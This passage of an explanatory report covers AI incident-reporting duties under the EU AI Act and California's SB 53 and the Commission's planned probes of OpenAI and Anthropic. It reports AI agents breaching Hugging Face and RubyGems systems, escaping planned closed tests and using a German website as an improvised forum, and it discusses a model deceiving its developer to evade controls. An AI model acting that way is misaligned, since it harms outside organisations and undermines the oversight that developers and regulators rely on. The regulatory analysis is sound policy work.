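Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrections "without undue delay". They must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

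It is difficult to decide which incidents count as serious. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, although stolen data or damaged servers might count as harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

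OpenAI seems to read the definition narrowly. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). It also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The rules may also be poorly suited to such cases. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one system fails once, even though several agents can cause harm together through a series of small actions.

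California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents more narrowly than the EU does. It includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

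The breach at Hugging Face injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena treat it as one that US law did not require OpenAI to report. Arnold has since called for mandatory reporting, arguing that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". LawAI, the legal research institute where he works, published the statement.

Neither law has yet produced a public finding of a defect in a model. In California this is partly by design, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In the EU, the AI Office received OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, but the public learned about the incident from the two companies. The Commission has publicly confirmed that a report on RubyGems was missing, but that is a reporting failure rather than a defect in a model.

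### The Commission's planned investigations

By late August, the AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

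The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies. They could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the agents entered the systems of any organisation based in the EU.

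The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover the tests. MLex (2026) reports that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. Huxiu adds that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. On this reading, a developer has no duty to report an incident that involves only an unreleased model, however much damage it causes.

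One reply is that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on real systems. The companies can answer that they had planned closed tests, and that an escape does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The other reply, which Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the matter, is that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Neither reply has been tested in court.

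The exemption is also harder to apply to the Hugging Face breach than to a test of a single unreleased model, because OpenAI's agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, OpenAI can't rely on the exemption for that model's part in the breach. But the unreleased model reportedly carried out most of the breach, and the next incident might involve only an unreleased model.

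Under rules in force since 10 August, the Commission can obtain technical access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so it won't have to rely on the companies' own reports if it opens proceedings. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces these rules.
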